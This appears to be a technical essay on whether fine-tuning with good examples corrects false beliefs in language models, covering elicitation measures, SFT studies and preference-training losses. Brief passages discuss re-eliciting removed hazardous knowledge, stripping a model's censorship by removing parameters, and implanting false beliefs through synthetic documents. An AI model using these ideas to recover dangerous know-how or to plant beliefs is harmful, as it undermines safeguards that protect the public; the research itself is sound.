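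Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit, so the researchers searched for short ones. Some programs contained a prompt, some a small set of changes to the weights, and some a set of training examples together with the code to fine-tune on them. The researchers compressed the examples using the model, so an answer to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store. The truth about chewing gum, at a probability of 0.30, would take about 1.7 bits, while an answer at 0.001 would take about 10. Demonstrations that the model might have written anyway therefore take few bits to store.

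The programs were very short. Without adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as a short paragraph, raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation.

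The definition also explains why Zhou and Raghavendra could both be right. A program of a few hundred bytes can achieve most of the performance on a task, while the last few points may need a far longer one. The definition also counts against the output-layer test, since retraining that layer required much longer programs than other methods and reached lower scores.

Post-training shortened the programs by a factor of several hundred to a few thousand. Starting from the base version of Olmo3 7B, it took about 5 million bits to reach the best maths score and 25 million to reach the best score for following instructions. Starting from the finished version, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Part of the reduction may have occurred because the developers included training data for both benchmarks in post-training. Post-training here also covers every stage after pretraining,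 so the result doesn't isolate what demonstrations contribute.

A related measure tries to tell bringing out an ability from teaching one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add up the model's loss on each training answer just before it trains on that answer. They then subtract what the same number of new answers would cost the finished model:

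$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on answer $i$ before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose two models train on 100 answers, and both start at a loss of 2 bits per answer and end at 0.2. If the first drops to 0.2 after a single example, it has absorbed 1.8 bits. If the second drops steadily over all 100, it has absorbed about 90. The first model probably had the ability already, and the example only showed which ability to use. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and that one example may be enough to show which kind of answer is wanted.

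*Bits That Count*, a companion paper from 2026, found this pattern in real models. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and controlled experiments tied the difference to what the model knew beforehand. Similarly, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed as much as half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

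### From eliciting to correcting

The argument that good examples can't correct a model seems to run like this:

1. Demonstrations change a model's behaviour by adding very little information.
2. Training that adds so little can only bring out what the model already has.
3. Whatever it doesn't bring out stays in the weights.
4. Whatever stays in the weights will come out again.
5. So demonstrations cannot correct what pretraining taught.

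For many tasks, demonstrations need to add very little information, because a very short program is enough. But that is the minimum, and a real fine-tuning run on a million demonstrations may add much more than a few kilobytes, even if a few kilobytes would have produced the same score. The finding also concerns tasks that the base model can nearly do. Nothing suggests that a thousand unfamiliar facts would fit into the same space.

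The news experiment shows that fine-tuning in general isn't limited to bringing out what a model already has. If a particular small set of demonstrations does only that, its ability to correct a falsehood depends on whether the model also contains the truth.

For a popular myth, the correct information is usually already in the model, since the pretraining text also includes pages that debunk the myth. The truthfulness column in the table above supports this. Its scores come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a common misconception. Changing the output layer alone raised the 7B model's score from 34% to 66%, so the model very likely already had most of what it needed to give the better answers.

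*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this more directly by asking several base models whether negated statements, such as "Lyon is not in Spain", were true. A simple classifier that read the models' internal states separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly, but the models' own answers were often wrong. Laubrock scored the answers with $d'$, which is zero at chance, negative when a model calls false statements true more often than true ones, and at most 4.54 in this test. After SFT, the score rose from 0.80 to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54 for Apertus, another open model. SFT had corrected wrong answers by getting the models to use information they already had.

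On a broader set of facts, SFT hardly helped. OLMo 2's score fell from 1.79 to 1.77, and Apertus's rose from 1.41 to 1.64. The classifier scored only about 2 on these facts, so there was much less unused knowledge to bring out. When a model doesn't contain the truth, elicitation cannot bring it out, and a developer must teach it. Raghavendra and colleagues showed that this can work for news, but a fact that contradicts what a model believes may be harder to teach than one that fills a gap.

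Even when a model already has the relevant knowledge, demonstrations can bring out the wrong rule. Laubrock trained OLMo 2 on 2,000 correctly labelled news articles written by people or by AI. On new articles from the same source, its $d'$ rose to 4.28, from −0.30 with ordinary fine-tuning data alone. On short chat messages, it was −0.58, worse than guessing. The base model already represented the features that separate human from AI news, and training taught it to use them to answer. In chats, those features lead to the wrong answer, so correct labels still taught the model something false about texts that the examples didn't cover. In the same way, a model could learn to give the right answer about gum when asked directly but still recommend scans.

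A short program that makes a model answer well contains little information, but that doesn't show whether knowledge that training didn't bring out is still in the weights. Similarly, a command that hides a file on a computer can be about as short as one that erases it, so we can't tell from the command's length whether the file still exists.

In the output-layer experiment, the pretrained knowledge survived because Chen and colleagues left the rest of the network alone. Ordinary SFT usually changes weights throughout the network, so Lin objects to treating fine-tuning as a detachable filter. Laubrock's results partly support this objection. In OLMo 2, copying over the fine-tuned model's internal representation of a negated statement, from a layer well before the output, transferred most of the repair. SFT had therefore changed how the model processed the statement as well as how it worded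 the reply. In three other models, the same copying transferred less than half of the repair.

But changing the same weights does not necessarily erase what they held. Lin describes DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers trained it to refuse or give the official line on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. After its release, some groups fine-tuned it on factual answers to those questions. It then refused less often, but the fine-tuning could have taught it the facts afresh. Other groups got it to answer by removing the parameters most closely linked to the censorship. If those answers were accurate, the facts had survived the censorship training, even though it changed the weights that held them.

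Lin's point therefore refutes the claim that SFT must leave old knowledge unchanged, but only tests on the weights can show whether SFT removes any.

Knowledge that stays in the weights can come out again, and how likely this is and how much it matters depend on the content. We can apply the program-length definition to the bad task as well as the good one. Let $T$ be the task of producing a working recipe for a nerve agent, and $\theta'$ the weights after fine-tuning. The model may refuse every ordinary request while $C(T_\delta \mid \theta')$ remains tiny, because a clever prompt or ten training examples would bring the recipe back. The knowledge is gone in the sense that matters only if this length is close to $C(T_\delta)$, the length without the model, so that the weights are no help to an attacker.

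For the myth, this test is almost uninformative, because a prompt of a few words can get even a model that never learned the claim to repeat it. The more important question is whether the model will state the myth again when the prompt doesn't contain it, and the myth's presence in the weights doesn't settle that.

The argument is also too broad. Lambert counts preference training and reinforcement learning as elicitation, so the argument would rule out those methods along with good examples.

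Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to judge whether releasing a model's weights makes a dangerous task easier. They tested it only on ordinary tasks, so their results do not show how much fine-tuning on good answers lengthens the shortest route to a harmful answer.

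## Correcting false beliefs with true answers

Fine-tuning on good examples should work best on false beliefs, because a true statement can replace each false one. How well it works depends on the model's state before fine-tuning. The model may already represent the true answer but fail to use it, assign high probability to a false one, or have no information on the subject. The same example has a different effect in each case, and it can do harm when the model has no information.

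### The model has the truth but answers wrongly

In Laubrock's study of six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, SFT repaired the answers of OLMo 2 and Apertus on negated statements. Each model judged 748 pairs of negated statements about cities, one true and one false, and 748 pairs of ordinary statements on many subjects. In this table, a score of 0 is chance and 4.54 is the maximum.

| Model | Negated statements, base | Negated statements, final | Diverse facts, base | Diverse facts, final |
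|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 1.41 | 1.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 | 0.81 | 1.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 | 1.79 | 1.84 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 | 1.64 | 1.97 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 | 1.61 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.94 | 1.77 |

The final models had all received further training besides SFT. For OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage, SFT alone accounts for the whole improvement. Nobody can check this for the Gemma models, and their base scores are unreliable because the base models rarely answered "True" or "False". Qwen3 and OLMo 3 had nothing to correct, and OLMo 3 got slightly worse.

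Laubrock gives a plausible explanation for the base models' errors. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, a classifier trained on plain statements to recognise truth, such as "Lyon is in France", got negated statements backwards. The main signal for truth in these models seems to reflect whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the word "not". "Lyon is not in Spain" then looks false because Lyon and Spain don't go together. After SFT, the same kind of classifier classified negated statements correctly. Laubrock didn't check whether the models' answers had followed this signal statement by statement.

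OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 939,344 conversations, of which only 2,685 asked whether something was true or false. Those few may have caused the change, or the model may have learned from the rest to read questions more precisely.

Other judgments improved little or got worse. On the diverse facts, the models had little unused knowledge to bring out. When they had to tell human writing from AI writing, the information was available, but the final model did worse than its base in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average drop was 0.34. On summaries of textbook chapters, Gemma 3 12B fell from 1.64 to 0.68. Where checkpoints could be compared, most of the decline came during SFT. Correct examples in the prompt helped somewhat, but even with 16 of them the final model did worse than its base in all five comparisons.

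Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus for questions about who or what had written a text and found none. Training on the 2,000 correctly labelled news articles worsened OLMo 2's judgment of short chats but improved its judgment of other kinds of text. Its score rose from −0.06 to 2.18 on local newspaper articles and from −0.12 to 1.39 on textbook summaries, although a different AI had written the machine versions of both. True answers therefore corrected the model's judgment well beyond the training texts, as long as the same cues distinguished human from machine writing.

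This result supports training on good examples, but negation is an unusually favourable case. The base models made one systematic mistake, so correcting it fixed hundreds of statements at once. Popular myths don't share a mistake like that, so learning to stop repeating the chewing gum myth doesn't teach a model whether people use only a tenth of their brains.

### The model is confidently wrong

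*Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that confident errors tend to be hard to correct with SFT, even though SFT pushes hardest against the wrong answers to which a model assigns the highest probability.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned models until the loss converged and then tested each one on its own training data. They turned every training example into a multiple-choice question that offered the original answer alongside plausible wrong ones. If the original answer described deep learning as a machine learning method based on neural networks, a wrong option might call it a rule-based system. Each model answered every question several times. An example counted as unlearned if the model picked the original answer less than 20% of the time, which with five attempts means never. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of the training examples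 were unlearned.

The model failed on many questions whose answers it had just seen, but Xue and colleagues attribute most of these failures to causes other than false beliefs. They attribute 18.7% to missing background knowledge, 17.4% to the model forgetting examples from early in training, 14.6% to too little training, 14.1% to contradictions within the training data, and 13.2% to conflict with what the base model had learned. If that last share holds for all unlearned examples, the ones that conflict with the base model make up about 2% of the training set. Xue and colleagues identify a conflict by a large difference between the model's predictions before and after SFT, which shows that training changed the model, but not that the model had believed something false.

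The change of format may also explain part of the puzzle. The models trained on free-text answers but were tested on multiple-choice questions, so a model could give the demonstrated answer to the original prompt and still pick the wrong option. It would then have learned the answer but failed to generalise it to another form of the same question, which is hardly more reassuring when the aim is to correct a false belief.

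Xue and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They had the base model answer the multiple-choice questions before any fine-tuning, and counted an example as a high-confidence error if the model gave a wrong option a probability above a set threshold. Across four datasets covering science, common sense, social situations and medicine, between 9.3% and 15.2% of examples were high-confidence errors.

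To correct false beliefs, the researchers collected documents with verified information about each question and continued pretraining the base model on a mix of these and general text. Then they ran SFT as before. The conflict rate fell by roughly a quarter. For Qwen 7B on the medical questions, it fell from 14.5% to 10.7%. Accuracy after SFT rose by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset.

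The documents helped, but about three quarters of the conflicts remained despite text chosen to correct them. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the form of the text, because the conflict experiment had no group that saw the same facts as extra demonstrations.

The same method lowered OLMo 2's scores on all six general benchmarks, by between 1.2% and 8.1%. The score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, fell by 4.3%. Xue and colleagues suggest that the model was going through a period of adjustment that might be temporary, but they have no later measurement that shows a recovery. Kaplan and colleagues found that new facts interfere with similar old ones and damage them, which would explain the losses without assuming a period of adjustment.

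### The model doesn't know the answer

Training a model on a true answer can make it less truthful if it has no information about the question. Leo Gao made an early version of this argument in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). Behaviour cloning means training a system to imitate an expert's demonstrations, and SFT is one form of it.

Suppose the expert uses some information $z$ that the model doesn't have. A model that imitates the expert as well as possible will give answer $a$ to prompt $x$ with probability:

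$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\; p_{\text{expert}}(a \mid x, z)$$

Here $p(z \mid x)$ is the model's own estimate of what the missing information might be. The formula describes someone who guesses $z$ and then acts as an expert who knew $z$ would. If the experts always state a person's birthplace outright, and the model thinks Paris is 40% likely and Lyon 30%, it will answer "Paris" 40% of the time and "Lyon" 30%, sounding completely certain each time. Gao stresses that the failure is silent, since nothing in the answer reveals the guess. Conversely, an expert who knows less than the model can teach it to gather information it doesn't need and then answer as badly as the expert would.

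John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in a 2023 talk that The Decoder reported. He pictures a model's knowledge as a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. If a demonstration gives the genre of Star Wars as science fiction and the graph contains this fact, the model learns to report what is in the graph. But if a demonstration names the Han Solo spin-off and the graph has no such film, the model learns to make up an answer, even though the demonstrated answer is correct. Training a small model on ChatGPT's answers should have the same effect, because ChatGPT's graph contains facts that the small model's lacks.

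Goldberg restated the argument at more length that year and gave it more weight than the general case for negative feedback. A model trained on an answer it doesn't know may just memorise the question and answer, which does little harm or good. Or it may generalise, and learn to answer whether or not it knows. Developers want models to generalise, so the problem gets worse as the training works better. Goldberg argues that developers also can't leave out the unknown facts, because they can't tell what the base model knows. Goldberg concludes that truthful answers require reinforcement learning, in which the model answers from its own knowledge and gets poor scores for what it makes up.

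In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction on short factual questions. They sorted facts by how reliably the base model could already answer, from always to never, and varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning set. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on questions it could previously answer fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it learned. Stopping training early avoided most of this loss, because by then the model had fitted the known facts but few of the unknown ones. The model did better overall when the set included facts it only sometimes got right than when it contained only the best-known facts.

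This result fits Schulman's account, but it also fits interference. If training on unknown facts only produced a habit of guessing, invented places with code names should have done about as much damage in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment as invented places with realistic names, since both were new to the model. The realistic names did far more. But that experiment measured whether the model still got old facts right, while a habit of guessing would show up mostly on questions the model can't answer. Guessing and interference could easily both be happening.

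### Training only on what the model knows

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied this guessing directly in *Stick to What You Know*, and their results support Schulman's diagnosis better than Goldberg's conclusion. They estimated what the base model knows and removed everything else from the training answers, an approach they call knowledge-aligned SFT.

The experiment started with 3,468 prompts and human-written answers from a public dataset. A stronger model split each answer into separate claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. The base model, Qwen3 4B, answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of its questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims were known by this test. The stronger model then rewrote the human-written answers without the unknown claims, and replaced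 an answer with a refusal if too little was left.

One experiment tested the effect of unknown claims directly, using three training sets with the same prompts, 1,777 answers each and the same 302 refusals. The sets were designed to differ only in the share of known claims in the answers. Each fine-tuned model then wrote biographies of 500 people.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims that were correct |
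|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, but only one refused often. It seems to have learned to refuse when it lacked the answer, as long as the demonstrations followed this rule consistently. When half of the factual claims broke the rule, this effect nearly disappeared. Schulman had thought that demonstrations could teach a model how to express uncertainty, but that teaching it when to do so would require reinforcement learning. Here, good examples alone taught the model a fair amount about when to express uncertainty.

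The full method raised the share of correct claims in the biographies from 36.0% with ordinary SFT to 56.2%, but the model refused 252 of the 500 requests and stated only about half as many correct facts. Nearly all the refusals were about people for whom the ordinary SFT model had made things up. On questions about invented concepts, the model refused 66% of the time instead of 44%, though a larger share of its refusals were mistaken.

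Becker and colleagues also tried a simpler method, replacing the human answers with the base model's own. This didn't help, with 34.0% of claims correct. Training a model on its own answers may reinforce the errors they contain.

Knowledge-aligned SFT, the procedure that best prevents fabrication, would also remove training answers that correct false beliefs. Suppose the base model repeats the chewing gum myth and a training answer gives the truth. The base model's replies to the five questions would contradict the true claim, so the method would classify it as unknown and delete it. Knowledge-aligned SFT scored 55.5 on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, against 54.4 for ordinary SFT. A developer who wants to prevent fabrication and also correct false beliefs would have to teach the facts in some other way before training the model to answer.

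Teaching a model facts can make it worse at judging what it knows. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, had models answer questions and also judge whether they could answer correctly. They scored the judgments by how often a question the model got right received a more confident "yes" than one it got wrong, so 0.5 is chance. SFT on factual answers made all seven models more accurate, by 2 to 12 percentage points, but made six of them worse at judging whether they could answer correctly. Qwen2.5-3B's judgment score fell from 0.739 to 0.519.

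In the main experiment, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on true answers to 5,000 trivia questions raised its accuracy on those questions from 68.0% to 87.4%, but lowered its accuracy on 1,000 other trivia questions from 67.2% to 54.6%.

The researchers then changed the demonstrations by having the model write its own response to each question and replacing only the words of the answer if it was wrong. For example, the model writes a sentence or two about *Pride and Prejudice* and credits Charlotte Brontë, and the correction replaces her name with Jane Austen's. Training targeted only the probability of the answer, not the rest of the response. Accuracy reached 96.6% on the trained questions and 67.9% on the others, slightly above its starting level on those.

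This is still positive-only training, since the model never trains on the wrong answer as a bad example. It probably works better because the correction follows words the model itself would write, which is where training needs to make the wrong answer less likely.

The corrections helped the model's judgment of its own knowledge less, and its score of 0.603 was still below the base model's 0.688. Fu and colleagues raised the score to 0.770 with further supervised training, which taught the model to say whether it could answer each question. The labels came from several points in the factual training, and they too were just correct answers, in this case to the question "can you answer this?"

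### Documents instead of dialogues

Good examples can be documents as well as dialogues. Xue and colleagues made a rough comparison of the two for facts that the base model lacked. On a set of medical questions, the share that the model learned rose from 65.3% to 66.8% when fine-tuning made ten passes through the demonstrations instead of two. It rose to 82.1% with continued pretraining on relevant documents, followed by SFT. The pattern was almost the same for legal, financial and technical questions. The documents supplied definitions and background from outside the training set, so they differed from the demonstrations in content as well as form, but they didn't mark any answer as wrong.

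In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes many varied texts that treat a claim as established, such as news reports, encyclopedia entries and research summaries, and the target model trains on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) examines how deeply a model comes to believe a claim after such training. The implanted claims were false, which makes the test demanding because the model had often already learned the correct information.

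They measured the depth of a belief in three ways. First, they tested whether the claim affects answers to questions that don't mention it, including rough numerical estimates several steps of reasoning away. For example, one could ask a model how many pieces of gum are in the stomach of someone who swallows one a week. A model that believes the myth should answer about 364, and one that believes the truth should answer one at most. A model that has only learned to recite the right sentence about gum might well answer 364. Second, they told the model to scrutinise its own belief and challenged it directly. Third, they used classifiers on the model's internal states to see whether it represented the implanted claim in the same way as things it had learned in pretraining.

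Asserting the claim in the prompt did not produce a deep belief, and neither did editing the weights directly, but training on synthetic documents often did. The implanted claims affected answers to distantly related questions, persisted when challenged, and were represented inside the model much like genuine knowledge. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world, such as a false law of gravity. Models could learn to assert these, but the beliefs were brittle, and the classifiers could distinguish them from real ones.

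If training on text that never labels anything as wrong can replace a true belief with a false one, it should also be able to replace a false belief with a true one. This should usually be easier. A false law of gravity conflicts with what a model knows about planets, tides and falling objects, and any of that knowledge can lead it back to the truth. The truth about gum agrees with what the model knows about digestion, so that knowledge should support the correction. Very little else depends on the myth, either. Correction would be harder if a model had learned a whole distorted history of some country, in which each false claim supports the others. Correcting one claim would then be like implanting a false law of gravity, and the documents would have to cover the whole history.

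It is less clear whether documents are inherently better than dialogues. A typical demonstration states a fact once, in answer to one question. A large set of documents states it in many wordings, along with its causes and consequences, so the training text resembles many more of the prompts where the fact matters. Dialogues could do some of this too. When Raghavendra and colleagues taught a model about recent news through direct questions, it got better at questions that needed an extra step. A fair comparison would put the same facts into dialogues and documents of equal length and variety. Kutasov and colleagues have compared documents with chat data, but for teaching conduct rather than specific facts. Until someone does the same for false beliefs, the poor results of short questions and answers shouldn't be taken as evidence against good examples in general.

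## What negative examples and preference pairs add

Good examples don't show a model which answers are bad, even if a developer adds more of them and makes them more varied. Goldberg argues from this that a learner who can propose answers and be told when they are wrong is harder to mislead than one who sees only demonstrations.

### A wrong rule that fits every good example

The argument resembles a result that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. In Gold's setting, the learner starts with a list of candidate languages, each of which is a set of strings. A teacher presents strings from the true language one at a time, in any order, and eventually presents every one. The learner guesses a language after each string and succeeds if the guesses settle on the right one.

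Suppose the candidates are the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers. If the true set is {1, 2, 3}, a learner who guesses the infinite set never sees an example that contradicts the guess. A more cautious learner guesses the smallest set that fits the examples so far. The teacher can then repeat 1 until the learner guesses {1}, add 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, and continue forever. Every number eventually appears, so the true set is the infinite one, but the learner never settles on it. The teacher can do this to any learner who can identify all the finite sets, so no strategy can identify every set on the list.

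Negative examples remove the difficulty. If the teacher goes through all the numbers and labels each one as in or out of the set, the learner can always guess the first candidate on its list that fits the labels so far. Every wrong candidate ahead of the true one eventually conflicts with a label, so the learner eventually settles on the true one.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies this to falsehoods by treating each language as the set of true statements in some possible world. A detector must work out whether a model ever produces a false statement. If the detector sees only true statements, it can succeed only for collections where a learner could identify the language in Gold's sense, which rules out most collections. If it also sees false statements labelled as false, it can succeed for every countable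 collection. Good examples are enough for some collections, such as the one where each candidate language is the set of multiples of some number, because the learner can guess the smallest number seen so far. The paper gives this collection as an impossible case, apparently by mistake.

A model that answers questions has an easier job than this detector, because it only has to produce good answers and needn't recognise all of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) that an algorithm can learn to produce new, valid strings from good examples alone, for every countable collection of infinite languages. It considers only candidate languages that fit the examples and lie inside every earlier candidate that also fits. Once the true language meets this condition, any later candidate that meets it lies inside the true language, so the algorithm can safely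 generate strings from the last one. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) calls generation "a much more tractable problem" than identification. However, the definition in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) lets the algorithm leave out some valid strings forever. A model could likewise avoid falsehoods by giving only a narrow range of safe answers.

Karbasi and colleagues compare Gold's stream of good examples to pretraining, but they assume all of those examples are true. Their theory therefore doesn't cover a model that has learned the gum myth from thousands of pages before fine-tuning starts. It also leaves out prompts and sets no limit on time or computing power.

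Gold's teacher may choose the worst possible order of examples, while a fine-tuning set is usually closer to a random sample. Karbasi and colleagues write that their results also hold for random examples, so randomness alone doesn't help, but it does help a learner who has some idea of how often each kind of example should appear. For such a learner, if a thousand random draws contain no number above 3, the infinite set is a poor explanation. Text can also label claims as false. "It is a myth that gum stays in the stomach for seven years" is a true statement that identifies a false one, so a good example can supply the information missing in Gold's setting.

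There was a similar dispute about how children learn language. Johnson (2004) sets out the argument that, if nobody corrects a child's grammar, some other mechanism, probably innate, must keep the child from guessing too broad a language. Johnson also notes that people disagree about what Gold's theorem shows. In fine-tuning, pretraining takes the place of innate knowledge, which helps if it favours the right rule and does harm if it favours the myth. Goldberg concludes from the theory only that a negligent teacher may or may not be a problem in practice.

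### How a bad answer enters the loss

The simplest way to train against a bad answer is the unlikelihood term. For an unwanted token with probability $p$, it adds this to the loss:

$$-\log(1-p)$$

The term is close to zero for an unlikely token and grows without limit as $p$ approaches one. Hong and colleagues describe its use to reduce repetition, where the unwanted tokens are those that appeared recently in the text.

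In the earlier prompt about how long gum stays in the stomach, the myth had a probability of 0.60 and the truth 0.30. One step of size one on this term lowers the myth's score by 0.60, the same as a step of SFT on the truth, but raises the truth's score by 0.45, compared with 0.70 for SFT. The myth's probability becomes 0.36 and the truth's 0.51, compared with 0.32 and 0.59 after SFT. So at a prompt in the training set, demonstrating the truth works slightly better than marking the myth as wrong.

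Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the good and the bad answer together. Its loss for one preference pair is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log r_+ - \log r_-)\big)$$

Call the prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y^+$ and the rejected one $y^-$. To get $r_+$, take the probability of $y^+$ under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and divide it by the probability of $y^+$ under a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually a copy made after SFT. $r_-$ is the same ratio for $y^-$. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, often 0.1, sets how strongly a change from the reference affects the loss. At the start, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$.

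Call the value of the $\sigma$ function $a$. As Ren and Sutherland show, the gradient is the difference between an SFT gradient for the chosen answer and one for the rejected answer, both multiplied by $\beta(1-a)$. If each answer is a single token, this gives:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_+} = -\beta(1-a), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_-} = \beta(1-a), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = 0 \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

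SFT on the chosen answer alone would lower every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. Training against the rejected answer raises those scores by the same amounts, so only the chosen and rejected tokens' scores change, by equal amounts in opposite directions.

ORPO, the method that Hong and colleagues built after their pilot study of SFT, needs no reference model. It adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

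$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y^+ \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y^- \mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}$$

$P$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so long answers don't count as less likely merely because of their length. The constant $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight, which was between 0.1 and 0.25 in the main experiments. If $P$ is 0.30 for the true answer and 0.60 for the myth, the odds are 0.43 and 1.5, and the penalty before weighting is 1.50. Swapping the two probabilities would reduce it to 0.25.

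Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses individual answers labelled desirable or undesirable rather than pairs, so a developer can use a complaint about one answer without finding a better answer to the same prompt. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* explains that the method draws on research showing that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

### What a preference pair cancels

On the related prompt, about a child who swallowed gum last spring, SFT made the model more likely to repeat the myth when only a short, confident style carried over from training.

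Now suppose that the chosen and rejected answers in a pair are both short, confident statements about digestion. Training then pushes the manner up and down equally, and only the difference in content remains. If that difference carries over and moves the truth's score up by one and the myth's down by one, their probabilities of 0.15 and 0.30 become about 0.41 and 0.11 before rescaling, with 0.55 for everything else. Dividing by the total of 1.07 gives the third row of this table:

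| Related prompt | Myth | Truth | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| SFT, if only the manner carries over | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| DPO, if scores move by one | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| DPO, if scores move by half | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

The truth started half as likely as the myth and ended nearly four times as likely. The sizes of these score changes are arbitrary (at $\beta = 0.1$, DPO would need about 20 steps of size one to move the scores by one), so the table shows only the direction of the effect, not which method is stronger. The comparison also assumes the worst case for SFT.

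The cancellation works only if the two answers match in everything except what the developer wants to correct. If the true answers are also longer and more polite, the model can learn to prefer length and politeness. KTO doesn't use pairs, so it can cancel the manner only on average, if the desirable and undesirable answers share a manner across the whole dataset.

Ren and Sutherland found some evidence that the contrast DPO teaches between good and bad content extends to new wordings, at least on the training prompts. During DPO, rephrasings of the chosen answers lost probability more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected ones, although the model had trained on neither.

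With longer answers, the exact cancellation happens only at the first token where the two answers differ, because after that they continue from different words. DPO directly trains the model against every later token of the rejected answer, including whatever follows "Sure, here is how", while SFT on a refusal has no direct effect on those tokens. This gives DPO an advantage against harmful answers, because a user might trick the model into starting one. But training against these later tokens also has side effects.

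### When both answers become less likely

When Nvidia trained its Nemotron-4 340B model with DPO in 2024, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell steadily while the gap between them grew, even when the chosen answers were good.

The loss permits this because, as Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO*, it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. For example, the reference model might give the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. If training raises the chosen answer to 0.8 and leaves the rejected one at 0.1, the ratio goes from 4 to 8 and the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ falls to 0.66. If training instead lowers the chosen answer to 0.2 and the rejected one to 0.01, the ratio goes to 20 and the loss falls further, to 0.62, even though the model now gives the chosen answer half as often as before. The total probability of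 all other answers, which nobody has checked, has risen from 0.50 to 0.79.

Nvidia's team added an SFT loss on the chosen answers to counter this. They also noticed that some rejected answers were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, and that DPO was training the model to avoid good answers. Their next method, reward-aware preference optimisation, used a reward model's scores to make the gap between two answers match their difference in quality.

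Adding an SFT loss to DPO is now a common remedy, but Cho and colleagues calculate that, with typical settings, the SFT loss pushes on the chosen answer at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. Much of what developers call preference training may therefore be training on good examples, with a smaller push against the bad ones.

### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland attribute the fall in both probabilities to what they call the squeezing effect. Training directly against an answer reverses a step of SFT. The unwanted answer's score falls, and every other answer's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of those answers gains the most.

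Suppose the model answers the question about gum with the myth 60% of the time, the truth 30% and a vague remark 9%. The remaining 1% of the time, it claims that gum stays in the stomach forever. A developer marks "forever" as wrong. The table shows what happens after steps of size one that train only against the marked answer:

| | Myth | Truth | Vague remark | "Forever" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
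| After one step against "forever" | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After three steps against "forever" | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
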